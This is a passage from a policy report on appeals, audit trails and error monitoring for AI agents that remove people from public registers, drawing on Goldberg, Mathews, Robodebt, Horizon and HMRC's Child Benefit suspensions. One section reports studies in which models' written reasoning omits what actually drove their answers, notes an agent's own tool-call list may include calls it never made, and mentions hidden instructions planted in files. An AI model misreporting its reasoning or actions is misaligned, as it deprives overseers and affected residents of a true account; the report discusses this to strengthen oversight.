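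The majority in *Mathews* expected most people to use an appeal that kept their benefits coming. If 20 per cent of people correctly removed appealed to gain time, the break-even harm at a 5 per cent error rate would rise to about €15,700, still well below the harm of losing a permit and a job. At a 0.5 per cent error rate, it would be about €160,000, and the office could refuse to offer such an appeal on cost alone. But the Court said that cost alone does not settle the matter. The calculation also overstates the cost because it includes some hearings that would otherwise take place after the loss.

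An office rarely knows its error rate when it starts, so it should begin with suspensive appeals and relax them only for minor entries where its decisions have proved accurate. It should also check the error rate for particular groups, not just the average. *Mathews* bases procedure on the risk of error in the general run of cases, not in rare exceptions, but an agent could be wrong about 0.5 per cent of everyone it removes and about 40 per cent of the subtenants it removes.

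### Who appeals and who wins

Few people appeal decisions about British disability benefits, but those who do often win. Personal Independence Payment helps with the extra costs of disability, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews most awards periodically. A claimant who disagrees with the result must ask the department to reconsider before appealing to a tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025.

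| | Reviews of existing awards | Decisions on initial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 2.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Share that people appealed | 4% | 7% |
| Share of appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 45% | 19% |
| Share of decisions that changed in the claimant's favour, among those decided at a hearing | 80% | 65% |
| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 1% | 3% |

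Tribunals overturned 1 per cent of all DWP reviews and 80 per cent of those they heard, but neither figure is the error rate. Most people had little reason to appeal, since 93 per cent kept an award after their review, and those who reached a hearing probably had stronger cases than average. People can also bring new evidence, so a reversal does not always mean that the first official misjudged the file.

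The parties in *Mathews* had the same argument. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent among people who appealed after the agency had reconsidered their cases, but 12.2 per cent among all denials, and 3.3 per cent if mistakes the agency corrected on reconsideration were left out. Both of the lower figures in effect count every unchallenged decision as correct.

To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the office makes 10,000 removals, 4 per cent are appealed, and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed. The office has confirmed 320 errors, or 3.2 per cent of removals. It knows nothing about the other 9,600 cases, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 3.2 to 99.2 per cent. Checking a random 200 of the unchallenged removals would narrow that range greatly.

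Michigan did check its unchallenged unemployment fraud findings, and reversed 70 per cent of them.

After a silent loss, people may not know there is anything to appeal until the deadline has passed. Some have no energy left to appeal. *Goldberg* quotes two scholars who wrote that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that few people on welfare have. At least 35 per cent of people whose reviews DWP reconsidered got no change and had not appealed by March 2026, although some may have accepted that the decision was right.

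Others fear contact with the authorities. Under the plan that Schofield alleges existed at the Social Security Administration, such contact could have ended in detention. People who stay away for that reason do not appear in any appeal statistics.

A removal can also take away the means to appeal. Erased residents who left Slovenia could not return without valid documents. In a country where people use a digital identity to reach public services, someone recorded as "departed" might be unable to log in to the appeals website.

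### Choosing the form of the appeal

An office should not remove a person's legal status, or any benefit that pays for food, rent or medicine, until the time to appeal has passed. If the person appeals within that time, the entry should stay as it is. Banks and employers should not see an "under appeal" label, because they might treat it as a removal. If someone appeals late because the notice never reached them, the office should put the entry back while it hears the case. The office can ask a judge for an exception for an individual who poses an immediate danger. A later refund is enough for small sums the person can manage without.

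The office should present its case first and give the person the rule it applied and all the evidence it used. Eldridge received a summary of the evidence, and his representative could read the whole file, but he was not allowed to read his own medical reports. *Goldberg* requires a chance to question adverse witnesses, and when software made the finding, the nearest equivalent is to examine the data and the search. The resident can explain the missing payslips only if she knows that the agent searched for them under a misspelt surname. Asking the agent afterwards why it removed her is a poor substitute because its answer may not match what it did. If the office can't produce the original search results within, say, two weeks, she should win the appeal.

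Appeals should be free. Of the cases the British immigration tribunal closed in April to June 2026, it struck out 17 per cent because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. That is about 2,900 appeals, roughly the same number as succeeded. Some of those people may have given up for other reasons, and many of the tribunal's cases concern new claims for asylum, not removals. Even so, a fee should not decide whether someone keeps a status they already hold. *Goldberg* did not require the state to provide a lawyer. Paying an independent advice centre to help people read their files would be cheaper than providing one, and could prevent some unnecessary hearings.

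Whoever decides an appeal should work outside the office that made the original decision. DWP changed 28 per cent of the review decisions it reconsidered, which helped many people quickly. Yet it conceded 45 per cent of the appeals that followed, and tribunals overturned most of the decisions that reached a hearing. New evidence may explain some of these reversals, but internal reconsideration cannot replace an outside decision.

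### Group remedies for software faults

A clerk's mistake usually affects one file, while a software fault can affect everyone whose records share an unusual feature. Suppose the agent wrongly removes 2,000 people from a register because it treats two spellings of a name as two different people. If 4 per cent of them appeal and all of them win, 80 people get their entries back and the other 1,920 stay off the register. Holding a separate hearing for each of the 2,000 people, at €500 each, would cost €1 million, even though every hearing would decide the same question about spelling.

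An office can also settle with everyone who complains without fixing the fault that led to the complaints. The *Goldberg* lawsuits had 20 named plaintiffs, and most of them got a hearing or their benefits back while the case was under way. New York had stopped paying Juan DeJesus because he refused treatment for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. It restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the court record indicated that anyone had resolved whether he used drugs. When DWP concedes an appeal before a hearing, that appeal also ends without a tribunal ruling. The concession may help the claimant, but other people with the same problem may never hear of it.

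Every successful or conceded appeal should therefore trigger a search for other removals that used the same rule, data source or version of the agent. If they all share the fault, the office should restore every affected entry without waiting for people to apply. An ombudsman or a charity should be able to bring a group challenge, because many affected people won't know they belong to the group.

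The main difficulty with a group appeal is that people affected by the same software fault may differ in other ways. Some of the 2,000 may really have emigrated. The group case should decide whether the spelling check was sound, and the office can then investigate each person separately while their entry stays in place. If the group loses, its members should still be able to appeal on their own facts.

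### When claimants use AI too

Suspensive appeals may have been practical when writing one took a day, but a language model can now draft one in a minute. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examined services where AI use might have caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. The researchers searched 12 countries with the help of language models and began with 2,288 candidate services. They included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other credible source who attributed the change to AI. They found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions.

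In 87 per cent of the cases, people seem to have used language models mainly to write text, then handled the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues infer that such flooding is probably widespread, but they do not claim that their data prove AI caused the surges or show how common they are. Only 25 cases had figures for volume over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT came out.

Cases at some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, rose 55 per cent in 2025, and the courts attribute much of the increase to AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that claimants' chances of success improved.

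British benefit appeals also rose to 46,000 in April–June 2026, 55 per cent more than in the same quarter a year earlier, though the Ministry of Justice does not attribute the rise to AI. Claimants won 60 per cent of the hearings, the same share as a year earlier. It is too early to tell whether the additional appeals are as strong as the old ones, because the average wait was 37 weeks and many of the cases that tribunals closed that quarter began before the increase.

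Governments can respond quickly by making appeals harder to file, such as by adding fees, in-person appointments or limits on the number of appeals. They had added barriers like these in 14 of the 84 cases, and had introduced their own AI tools in 21. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to work in most cases, but warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. They would prefer governments to prepare by redesigning services and checking people's digital identities. Identity checks for appeals against removal need an alternative, such as a visit to any public office, or they will lock out the people whose identity records are wrong.

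An office that removes people in bulk largely controls how many appeals it faces. In the table above, appeals rise from 224 to 2,120 a month as the error rate rises from 0.5 to 40 per cent. The office could let the agent propose new removals only while the oldest pending appeal is less than, say, 30 days old. If a surge in appeals pushed the wait past that limit, removals would stop and existing entries would stay in place. West Bengal instead deleted 2.7 million voters before tribunals had heard their appeals.

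Some of the flooding comes from people trying to remove others. The 84 cases include organised campaigns that challenged American voters' registrations in bulk. Limits on how many filings each person can make are sensible there, because a person defending their own entry needs only one appeal, while someone attacking other people's entries may file thousands.

#### Would AI help even the balance?

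AI could help people understand a notice, gather documents and meet deadlines, especially if they cannot afford a lawyer. It won't help someone who does not know they have lost anything. The most capable agents also cost money, and models still make mistakes about benefits law. The German cases suggest that making appeals easier to write produces more of them, but by itself may not make them better. An assistant would be more useful if it could read the office's evidence. It could then compare the resident's file with her payslips, find the misspelt surname in seconds and write one paragraph about it.

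#### Should AI decide appeals against AI?

The best argument for letting AI decide appeals is speed. A 65-week immigration appeal can seriously harm a person even if they win, and an AI system could read the file the day it arrived. But a second model may misread a rule the same way the first did, even if another company built it, and the appeal would then confirm the mistake. The person would also lose the chance to persuade someone who can question them and judge whether they are telling the truth.

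An office can get much of the speed of AI by letting it allow appeals but not dismiss them. If the bakery's payroll records confirm that the resident worked there last week, the system can close the case in her favour the same day. Every other appeal goes to a person outside the office, who hears it without seeing the system's opinion. The main risk is forged evidence, such as the AI-generated medical certificates Brazil already faces. Staff should check a random sample of the appeals the system allows, and the system should confirm documents with whoever issued them.

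## Keeping an audit trail of every change

When the resident appeals against her "departed" entry, an investigator has to find out why the office thought she had left, then find everyone else it removed for the same bad reason. Both tasks depend on an audit trail, a protected record of who or what changed an entry, when, on what evidence and under which rule. The office has to record these details when the entry is changed, because wage records change, suppliers withdraw old models and officials forget.

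### One removal, line by line

A basic log might show that an account called "batch07" changed her status at 16:52, but not why. The table shows a fuller entry with invented details. Her surname is Petrosyan, but the bakery's payroll lists her as Petrossian.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Record 40718, Ani Petrosyan |
| Old and new value | Residence: "resident" to "departed" |
| Time of the change | 14 May 2027, 16:52 |
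| Date from which it counts | 1 March 2027, when the registry's letter came back |
| Evidence and source | Returned envelope (post room scan); no electricity account (power company); no employer (payroll data) |
| Rule and version | Rule R-12, version 3 |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version; instruction set 41, with the full text saved |
| Tool calls | 12, including a payroll search for exactly "PETROSYAN", with no results; no other spelling tried |
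| Permission used | Agent: draft only. The update program made the change under approval 5519 |
| Responsible official | J. Moreau, who had the file open for 41 seconds and did not open the payroll search |
| Notice sent | Letter to the cousin's flat, 15 May; came back 24 May |
| Systems informed | Immigration office, health insurer, benefits office and electoral roll, 15 May |

The entry makes it easy to see that this removal breaks several of the limits suggested earlier. It also records the exact search behind "no employer", so an investigator can spot the misspelling.

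The entry needs two dates because the removal takes effect from 1 March, 74 days before it was made. The benefits office may now treat more than ten weeks of child benefit as an overpayment, and the bakery may appear to have employed someone without a permit.

Tool calls are the commands an agent sends to other software and the replies it gets. The software that receives the commands should record them, because the agent's own list could include a call it never made. The office should also save every document the agent read. These records take little storage. A million cases with 12 calls each, at 20 kilobytes a call, take up 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

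The log should name an official because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, AI can spread responsibility among the official who relied on a system, the agency that deployed it and the company that built it. But Moreau may have had 400 files to approve that day, so the office should also record who approved the rule and who set the workload.

### Finding everyone with the same fault

Suppose a lawyer discovers that version 3 of rule R-12 accidentally dropped an exception for subtenants without an electricity account. The office can find everyone it removed under that version with a short query:

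```
SELECT person, changed_at, systems_informed
FROM audit_trail
WHERE new_value = 'departed'
  AND rule = 'R-12'
  AND rule_version = 3;
```

The query returns each person whose status that version of the rule changed to "departed", along with when the change happened and which systems need a correction. Suppose it finds 1,860 people. If the log had recorded the rule but not its version, the list might have included thousands more whom the office had removed under earlier, sound versions.

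The spelling fault needs a separate query for removals in which an exact payroll search found nothing and the agent tried no other spelling. If this query finds 900 people, 310 of whom are already on the first list, the office has 2,450 cases to reopen across both lists. Slovenia's interior ministry had no such log and was still revising its count of erased residents 17 years later.

### Making the log hard to rewrite

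The simplest protection is a log that software can add to but never overwrite. Staff correct a mistake by adding a new line and leaving the old one in place. Without such a log, a software fault can destroy or hide records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the English courts service's software that lost evidence, overwrote it or made it seem to have vanished, and a cover-up that came to light only in August 2025.

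The register should also keep its history, recording both when a fact was true and when the office believed it. Database designers call this a bitemporal record. If the office corrected the resident's entry on 20 August 2027, her record would then have four rows.

| Status | Counts from | Counts until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 2019 | No end date | 2019 | 14 May 2027 |
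| Resident | 2019 | 1 March 2027 | 14 May 2027 | 20 August 2027 |
| Departed | 1 March 2027 | No end date | 14 May 2027 | 20 August 2027 |
| Resident | 2019 | No end date | 20 August 2027 | Still current |

If the bakery checked her status on 1 June, its answer came from the third row. An ordinary database would keep only the last row after the correction. It would then look as if the bakery had dismissed her for no reason, and she would struggle to prove that the registry had caused her dismissal.

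Someone inside the agency might still try to alter the log. To expose such changes, software computes a short code for each entry, called a hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes "41 seconds" to "14 minutes", recomputing the hashes gives different values for that entry and every one after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could replace all those hashes, so the office has to send the latest one each night to somebody it doesn't control. That single 64-character hash covers every entry up to that point. In 1995 the American company Surety began publishing codes of this kind in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, because nobody could retrieve and change every printed copy.

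A hash can reveal a deletion but can't restore the missing text, so a court, a national archive or the public auditor needs to hold a full copy.

Sealing a log also does nothing about false entries or unlogged changes. The database should refuse any change to the register unless it saves the log entry in the same step. Once a month, the auditor can rebuild the register from the log and compare it with the actual register. Staff who maintain databases can often bypass these controls, so they should get direct access only for a few hours at a time, with a second person's approval and a recording of the session. These controls would not have stopped American officials from entering death dates for living immigrants, but they would have shown who did it.

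### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An investigator could also ask the agent why it removed the resident, or read the reasoning it wrote while working. The answer or the reasoning might contain a useful lead, but neither reliably shows what caused the decision.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation can still omit what influenced the answer.

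Planted hints are an artificial test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues instead asked models pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and justified each answer fluently. This happened in 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These models are now out of date. The problem seems much rarer when nothing in the file pushes the model towards an answer, but a registry's files may well contain something that does, such as a landlord's hidden instruction.

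The investigator can get better evidence by rerunning the saved case 20 times as it was and 20 times with the bakery's payslip added. If the agent recommends removal nearly every time without the payslip and never with it, the failed payroll search probably decided the case. This requires the original model, so the office's contract should oblige the supplier to keep that version available for as long as people can appeal.

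#### Checking explanations against the law

Software can also test whether the reason given in a letter, if true, would justify the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes such a checker, built for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. OpenAI's o1 language model translated the programme's regulations into logical rules, each with its legal citation, and then translated the county's explanation into the same form. A conventional logic program checked whether the rules, the explanation and the decision were logically consistent.

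In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's food assistance because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was above the limit, which the researchers took to be $2,082. The checker accepted this explanation. When the researchers changed the decision to an approval but kept the explanation, the checker reported a contradiction and named the income rule.

They did the same with 50 cases from appeal hearings, and the checker judged about 98 per cent of the explanations correctly. It was worse at identifying the rule involved, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed rules and wrongly named ones. Reversing a decision also creates an obvious contradiction, whereas errors in real letters may be subtler or involve several rules at once.

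An office could use a checker like this to stop letters whose stated reason could never justify the loss. It would not have helped the resident, because the explanation "You have left the country, so your residence has ended" was legally sound but factually false.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when only one side has the logs. Fujitsu built the Horizon accounting software for the subpostmasters who run local branches. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's figures, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

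Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, kept calling the helpline about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, failed to prove the software was at fault, and in 2007 was left owing about £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that defects in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls, as Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* notes. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. If a log attributes such changes to the branch, the wrong person gets the blame, which is why the resident's entry records both the official and the permission used.

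English criminal law once required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, that this made prosecutions difficult. Parliament repealed the rule in 2000, according to the Law Gazette, leaving a presumption that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) argues that the presumption should cover only instruments that courts accept as generally trustworthy, and was never meant to let in all electronic evidence.

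It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case, although it can in effect make defendants prove that a computer was wrong. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to BCS, the professional body for computing. If the ministry is right, abolishing the presumption would not be enough, because a defendant who can't see the logs can do little to contest a prosecutor's assurance that the software works.

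#### The law in late 2026

The presumption still applies in England and Wales. The government asked for evidence on it in January 2025, and in March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it. Her amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required them to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister said that France, Germany and India already have stricter rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules and guidance.

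Progress since then has been modest. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked (*1 May 2026 minutes*). It approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the purpose of the changes as encouraging compliance with existing conditions, which is much narrower than abolishing the presumption. Even those changes do not appear in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October.

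Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how anyone could contest a computer error "without having proper access to the system", as Parallel Parliament records. A registry can address this in its own appeals before the law changes. It can send the person the full log entry with the notice of removal, and accept the burden of proving that the software worked whenever they dispute the result. It would need that proof only in contested cases, which should ease the committee's reasonable worry about cost.

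### Letting people see who has looked

People can catch some errors themselves if they can see how offices use their records. Estonian government databases exchange data through a shared system called X-Road, which logs each exchange. Since 2017 the state portal has also had a data tracker, where people can log in with their digital identity to see which authorities have consulted their data in the connected registers, and when. If they don't recognise a look-up, they can ask that authority to explain it.

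The tracker covers only the registers whose keepers have connected it, and authorities can hide look-ups made for a criminal investigation. It is designed mainly to show who has read a record, not what they concluded. Many people will never check it, and even if the resident did, she might see that the registry had searched her payroll data on 14 May and see no cause for concern.

A registry that copies the idea should therefore list changes as well as look-ups, and alert people by text or email when their status changes. It should also let people use the tracker after their status has ended, and offer the same information at a counter to those who cannot log in.

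### When the log becomes a dossier

A log this detailed is a surveillance risk. The resident's log shows where she works, whom she lives with and which offices have looked up her record. A single line recording an address search could endanger a woman hiding from a violent husband. A government that wanted to deport people could start with the list of everyone it had marked as departed. The log also records how officials work, and if managers use review times like the 41 seconds to rank staff, some will leave files open without reading them.

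A less detailed log would reduce these risks but make wrongful removals harder to prove, and the office already holds much of the sensitive information elsewhere. It seems better to keep the detail and restrict who can read it. The office can encrypt each person's details under a separate key, held by the appeals body, and leave only the rule, version and dates readable. The outside organisation that holds the full copy doesn't need the keys. An investigator could count the people affected by rule R-12 without seeing their names, and ask for the keys only to reopen their cases. The log should record everyone who reads it, and the law should forbid other uses, such as immigration enforcement.

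Separate keys also make deletion possible in a log that nobody can overwrite. When the office destroys a person's key, their details become unreadable, but the chain of hashes stays intact. It could do this after two or three years for records of routine look-ups, but records of removals need to last much longer, since one of Slovenia's erased residents took ten years to find out about the erasure. Before Horizon, some British Post Office branches used a floppy-disk program called Capture. According to Parallel Parliament, when Lord Beamish first raised its faults, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, and campaigners had to piece the details together from people who came forward. In one of the Capture cases now before the Court of Appeal, the convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for the result.

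## Detecting mass errors early

An audit trail helps investigators work out afterwards what went wrong, but to limit the damage, somebody has to notice the errors while the removals are still going on. In five of the cases described so far, noticing took between three months and seven years.

| Case | Started | Stopped or ruled unlawful | Time | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia's erased residents | February 1992 | February 1999 | 7 years | Erased residents and the Ombudsman, then the Constitutional Court |
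| Dutch childcare benefit | 2013 | October 2019 | About 6 years | Parents' lawyers, journalists, the Ombudsman and MPs |
| Robodebt | April 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 7 months | Recipients, journalists and tribunals |
| Michigan's MiDAS | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months | Claimants, their lawyers and journalists |
| UK Child Benefit | August 2025 | End of October 2025 | 3 months | Claimants, MPs and journalists |

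### Who noticed first

Outsiders did most to force the change in all five cases. The Slovenian public did not know about the erasure in the 1990s, and only the Human Rights Ombudsman's annual reports warned that it affected a larger number of people, according to the Peace Institute's *Constitutional Court decisions*. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, credits the Dutch parents' lawyers, whose work led to press coverage and questions from the Ombudsman and MPs.

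Yet the authorities often had warning signs of their own. In Michigan, fraud claims jumped as soon as MiDAS started, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). The state audit found that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that reached them (Michigan Public, 2016). Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest officials should have known about a fault in the imported data more than a year before they stopped relying on the system alone (Government Technology). By August 2015, a legal clinic at the University of Michigan was among a growing number of public critics (Michigan Public, 2015). The agency then quietly scaled back the programme after heavy media attention, according to The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty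 unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*.

In Australia, the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a 2017 tribunal decision against Robodebt. She told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. If one clerk had recorded the result and main reason for each Robodebt appeal, the records would have shown that tribunals kept rejecting averaging. The commission recommended a system for bringing significant decisions to senior officials' attention, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems.

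Even a clear warning may not lead to action. In June 2017 an Australian Senate committee recommended pausing Robodebt, but the government continued the scheme for another 29 months.

These cases became scandals because nobody inside stopped them in time, so they cannot show how often internal monitoring works. But in such cases an office can hold the evidence for months while nobody is responsible for acting on it.

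### Six indicators

| Indicator | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removals per week against the usual number | A sudden jump, as in Michigan's fraud findings | A planned increase looks the same |
| Share reversed on review or appeal | Decisions that fail when someone looks again | Arrives late, and only from people who object |
| Share without a reply | Letters that go astray or that people cannot follow | People who really have left do not reply either |
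| Calls per open case | Surprise and confusion | Managers may expect the calls |
| Differences between groups and places | A gap in one region's data, or a check that fails for certain names | Small groups vary a lot by chance |
| Later signs of life | Removed people who still earn wages, visit clinics or send children to school | Takes weeks, and misses people with no job or doctor |

Robodebt's designers wanted to make as many checks in a week as the department usually made in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. An alarm based on the number of checks would have gone off at once, and managers would have ignored it because they had planned the increase.

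Differences between groups can help detect errors early because they appear before anyone knows which decisions were wrong. In West Bengal, officials referred Muslim voters for judicial scrutiny far more often than Hindu voters. That gap justified checking the software before deleting any voters, though it didn't prove an error.

Signs of life come closest to direct evidence, but a wrongful removal can stop them. If the bakery dismisses Ani Petrosyan because her permit has lapsed, her wages stop and she looks even more like someone who has emigrated. The office should therefore look at the period before the removal took effect. On 14 May the registry changed her entry to show that she had left on 1 March, but the bakery had paid her throughout March and April. A monthly search for payslips issued between those two dates would find her, provided it tried more than one spelling of her name.

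### Calls to HMRC, week by week

Of the five cases, only the British Child Benefit case has published weekly figures. The National Audit Office compares the calls HMRC handled with its active enquiries, meaning those still open at some point in the week.

| Week starting | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% |
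| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

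Suppose HMRC had set an alarm for any week in which calls exceeded 10 per cent of active enquiries. The figure for 11 August was just below that threshold, and the alarm would have sounded on about 6 October, once the previous week's figures were in. HMRC says it realised around mid-October that it had to act, so the alarm would have warned it little more than a week earlier. By 6 October, HMRC had already opened 9,564 enquiries.

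HMRC then took about two weeks to stop opening cases. If an alarm had sounded on 6 October and HMRC had taken as long to respond, it would still have opened about 18,000 cases. An alarm that halted new cases immediately would have prevented about 14,200 suspensions, so the power to halt them mattered more than the extra week's warning.

The 10 per cent threshold also relies on hindsight. An 8 per cent threshold would have triggered an alarm in the week of 11 August, when HMRC had opened fewer than 1,000 enquiries. The alarm would have been correct, since HMRC had already moved the payroll check to the end of the process. But 85 calls would have been easy to dismiss, and the share fell to 5 per cent by early September.

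Much of the change in the last column comes from changes in the number of active enquiries. The share dropped to 4 per cent in the week of 15 September because HMRC opened so many new cases, and few of those families can have had time to read their letters and call. It reached 19 per cent after HMRC had stopped opening cases, in a week when calls fell by 400. Dividing calls by the enquiries opened the week before gives 62 per cent for the week of 8 September and 61 per cent for the week of 20 October, with a low of 28 per cent in between. Families may therefore have been calling at about the same rate before the expansion as at its height.

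HMRC also had reason to find the calls reassuring. An internal report said that suspending payments would prompt people to get in touch and confirm their eligibility, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but only about one in 290 of the families receiving it were affected by the suspensions. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC already had ways to share weekly management information and feedback from its compliance teams, so a lack of reports was not the problem.

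### Checking 100 early cases

About 92 per cent of the suspensions came after HMRC expanded the rollout on 15 September. None of the earlier cases had been decided by then, so HMRC had no reversal rate to monitor, but it could have estimated one. Staff could have randomly picked 100 of the roughly 1,500 enquiries opened by the end of August, searched the payroll data and phoned each family. At two hours a case, five people would have finished in a week.

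For a share p measured in a random sample of n cases, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With p at 60 per cent and n at 100, the margin of error is just under 10 percentage points. If the early cases resembled the later ones, HMRC would probably have found that between 50 and 70 of the 100 families were entitled to their money. In the pilot, the equivalent figure was 39. If the rollout had still been working as well as the pilot, fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would have contained 60 or more entitled families.

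The early cases might have differed from the later ones, for instance if HMRC had started with one region. HMRC could have checked this by taking a second sample after the expansion.

If 39 per cent of the remaining 21,800 families were ineligible, a two-week delay would have cost about £670,000 in Child Benefit payments to them, at an average of about £40 a week per family. HMRC could have reclaimed some of this sum, which equals about 1 per cent of what the rollout saved.

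### Why an alarm needs an agreed limit

Even a finding of 60 wrongful suspensions in 100 might not have stopped the rollout. HMRC judged the pilot a success although 39 per cent of the families in it were not found ineligible. It pointed out that its other Child Benefit enquiries did worse, and that its earlier tax-credit enquiries found fraud or error only about 40 per cent of the time, about the same rate as in a rollout with 60 wrongful suspensions in 100.

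HMRC had also predicted that the scheme would affect less than 1 per cent of eligible Child Benefit recipients. That prediction held, because the roughly 14,400 eligible families affected were about 0.2 per cent of all recipients. An office should set its error limit as a share of the people who lose a benefit or legal status, rather than of all recipients.

According to the Venice Commission, the Dutch tax authority's anti-fraud team assumed that 80 per cent of the recipients it investigated were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". Its investigation of one childminding agency eventually found no fraud. Ten honest checks of randomly chosen families could have ended that investigation, because if 80 per cent of the agency's families had been cheating, the chance of finding no fraud in any of the ten would have been 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

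Officials should agree on the limit in writing before they see any results. If they consider a wrongful removal nine times as harmful as leaving an ineligible person in place, the formula for the decision rule gives a limit of 10 per cent. They could then check 100 removals and act on the number of errors:

- with four or fewer, the office continues;
- with five to 15, it holds the pace steady and checks 200 more;
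- with 16 or more, it stops.

If the true error rate were 10 per cent, a sample would contain four or fewer errors about 2 per cent of the time, and 16 or more about 4 per cent of the time.

### What a clean sample proves

The limit for legal status should be far below 10 per cent, so 100 cases are too few. The 3/n rule for testing an agent also applies here. If 300 checked removals contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 10,000 people per million removed. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). One error in the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and three raise it to about 2.6 per cent.

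A random sample of 300 removals gives nearly the same information about 10,000 removals as about a million, so the size of the register hardly matters. Staff need to draw the sample from the removals rather than from every file the agent has read. If 2 per cent of files end in removal, a random 300 files will contain about six removals, and even if all six are correct, that is compatible with an error rate of 39 per cent among removals.

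Checking 100 removals a week adds up to 5,200 a year. If all were correct, the upper limit on the likely error rate would fall to about 0.06 per cent, but only if the agent, its instructions and its data had stayed the same all year.

### Small groups and false alarms

The match was usually wrong in Northern Ireland, but anyone watching only the average for the whole rollout would have missed this. On figures from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), leaving out the families there lowers the overall eligible share only from about 61 to 60 per cent.

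A small separate sample of Northern Irish families would have been enough. If staff had checked 20, they would probably have found about 18 entitled to the benefit. If the true share there had been 60 per cent, as elsewhere, fewer than one in 200 such samples would have included 18 or more entitled families.

Besides the groups that the data may cover badly, the office should watch those that discrimination law protects.

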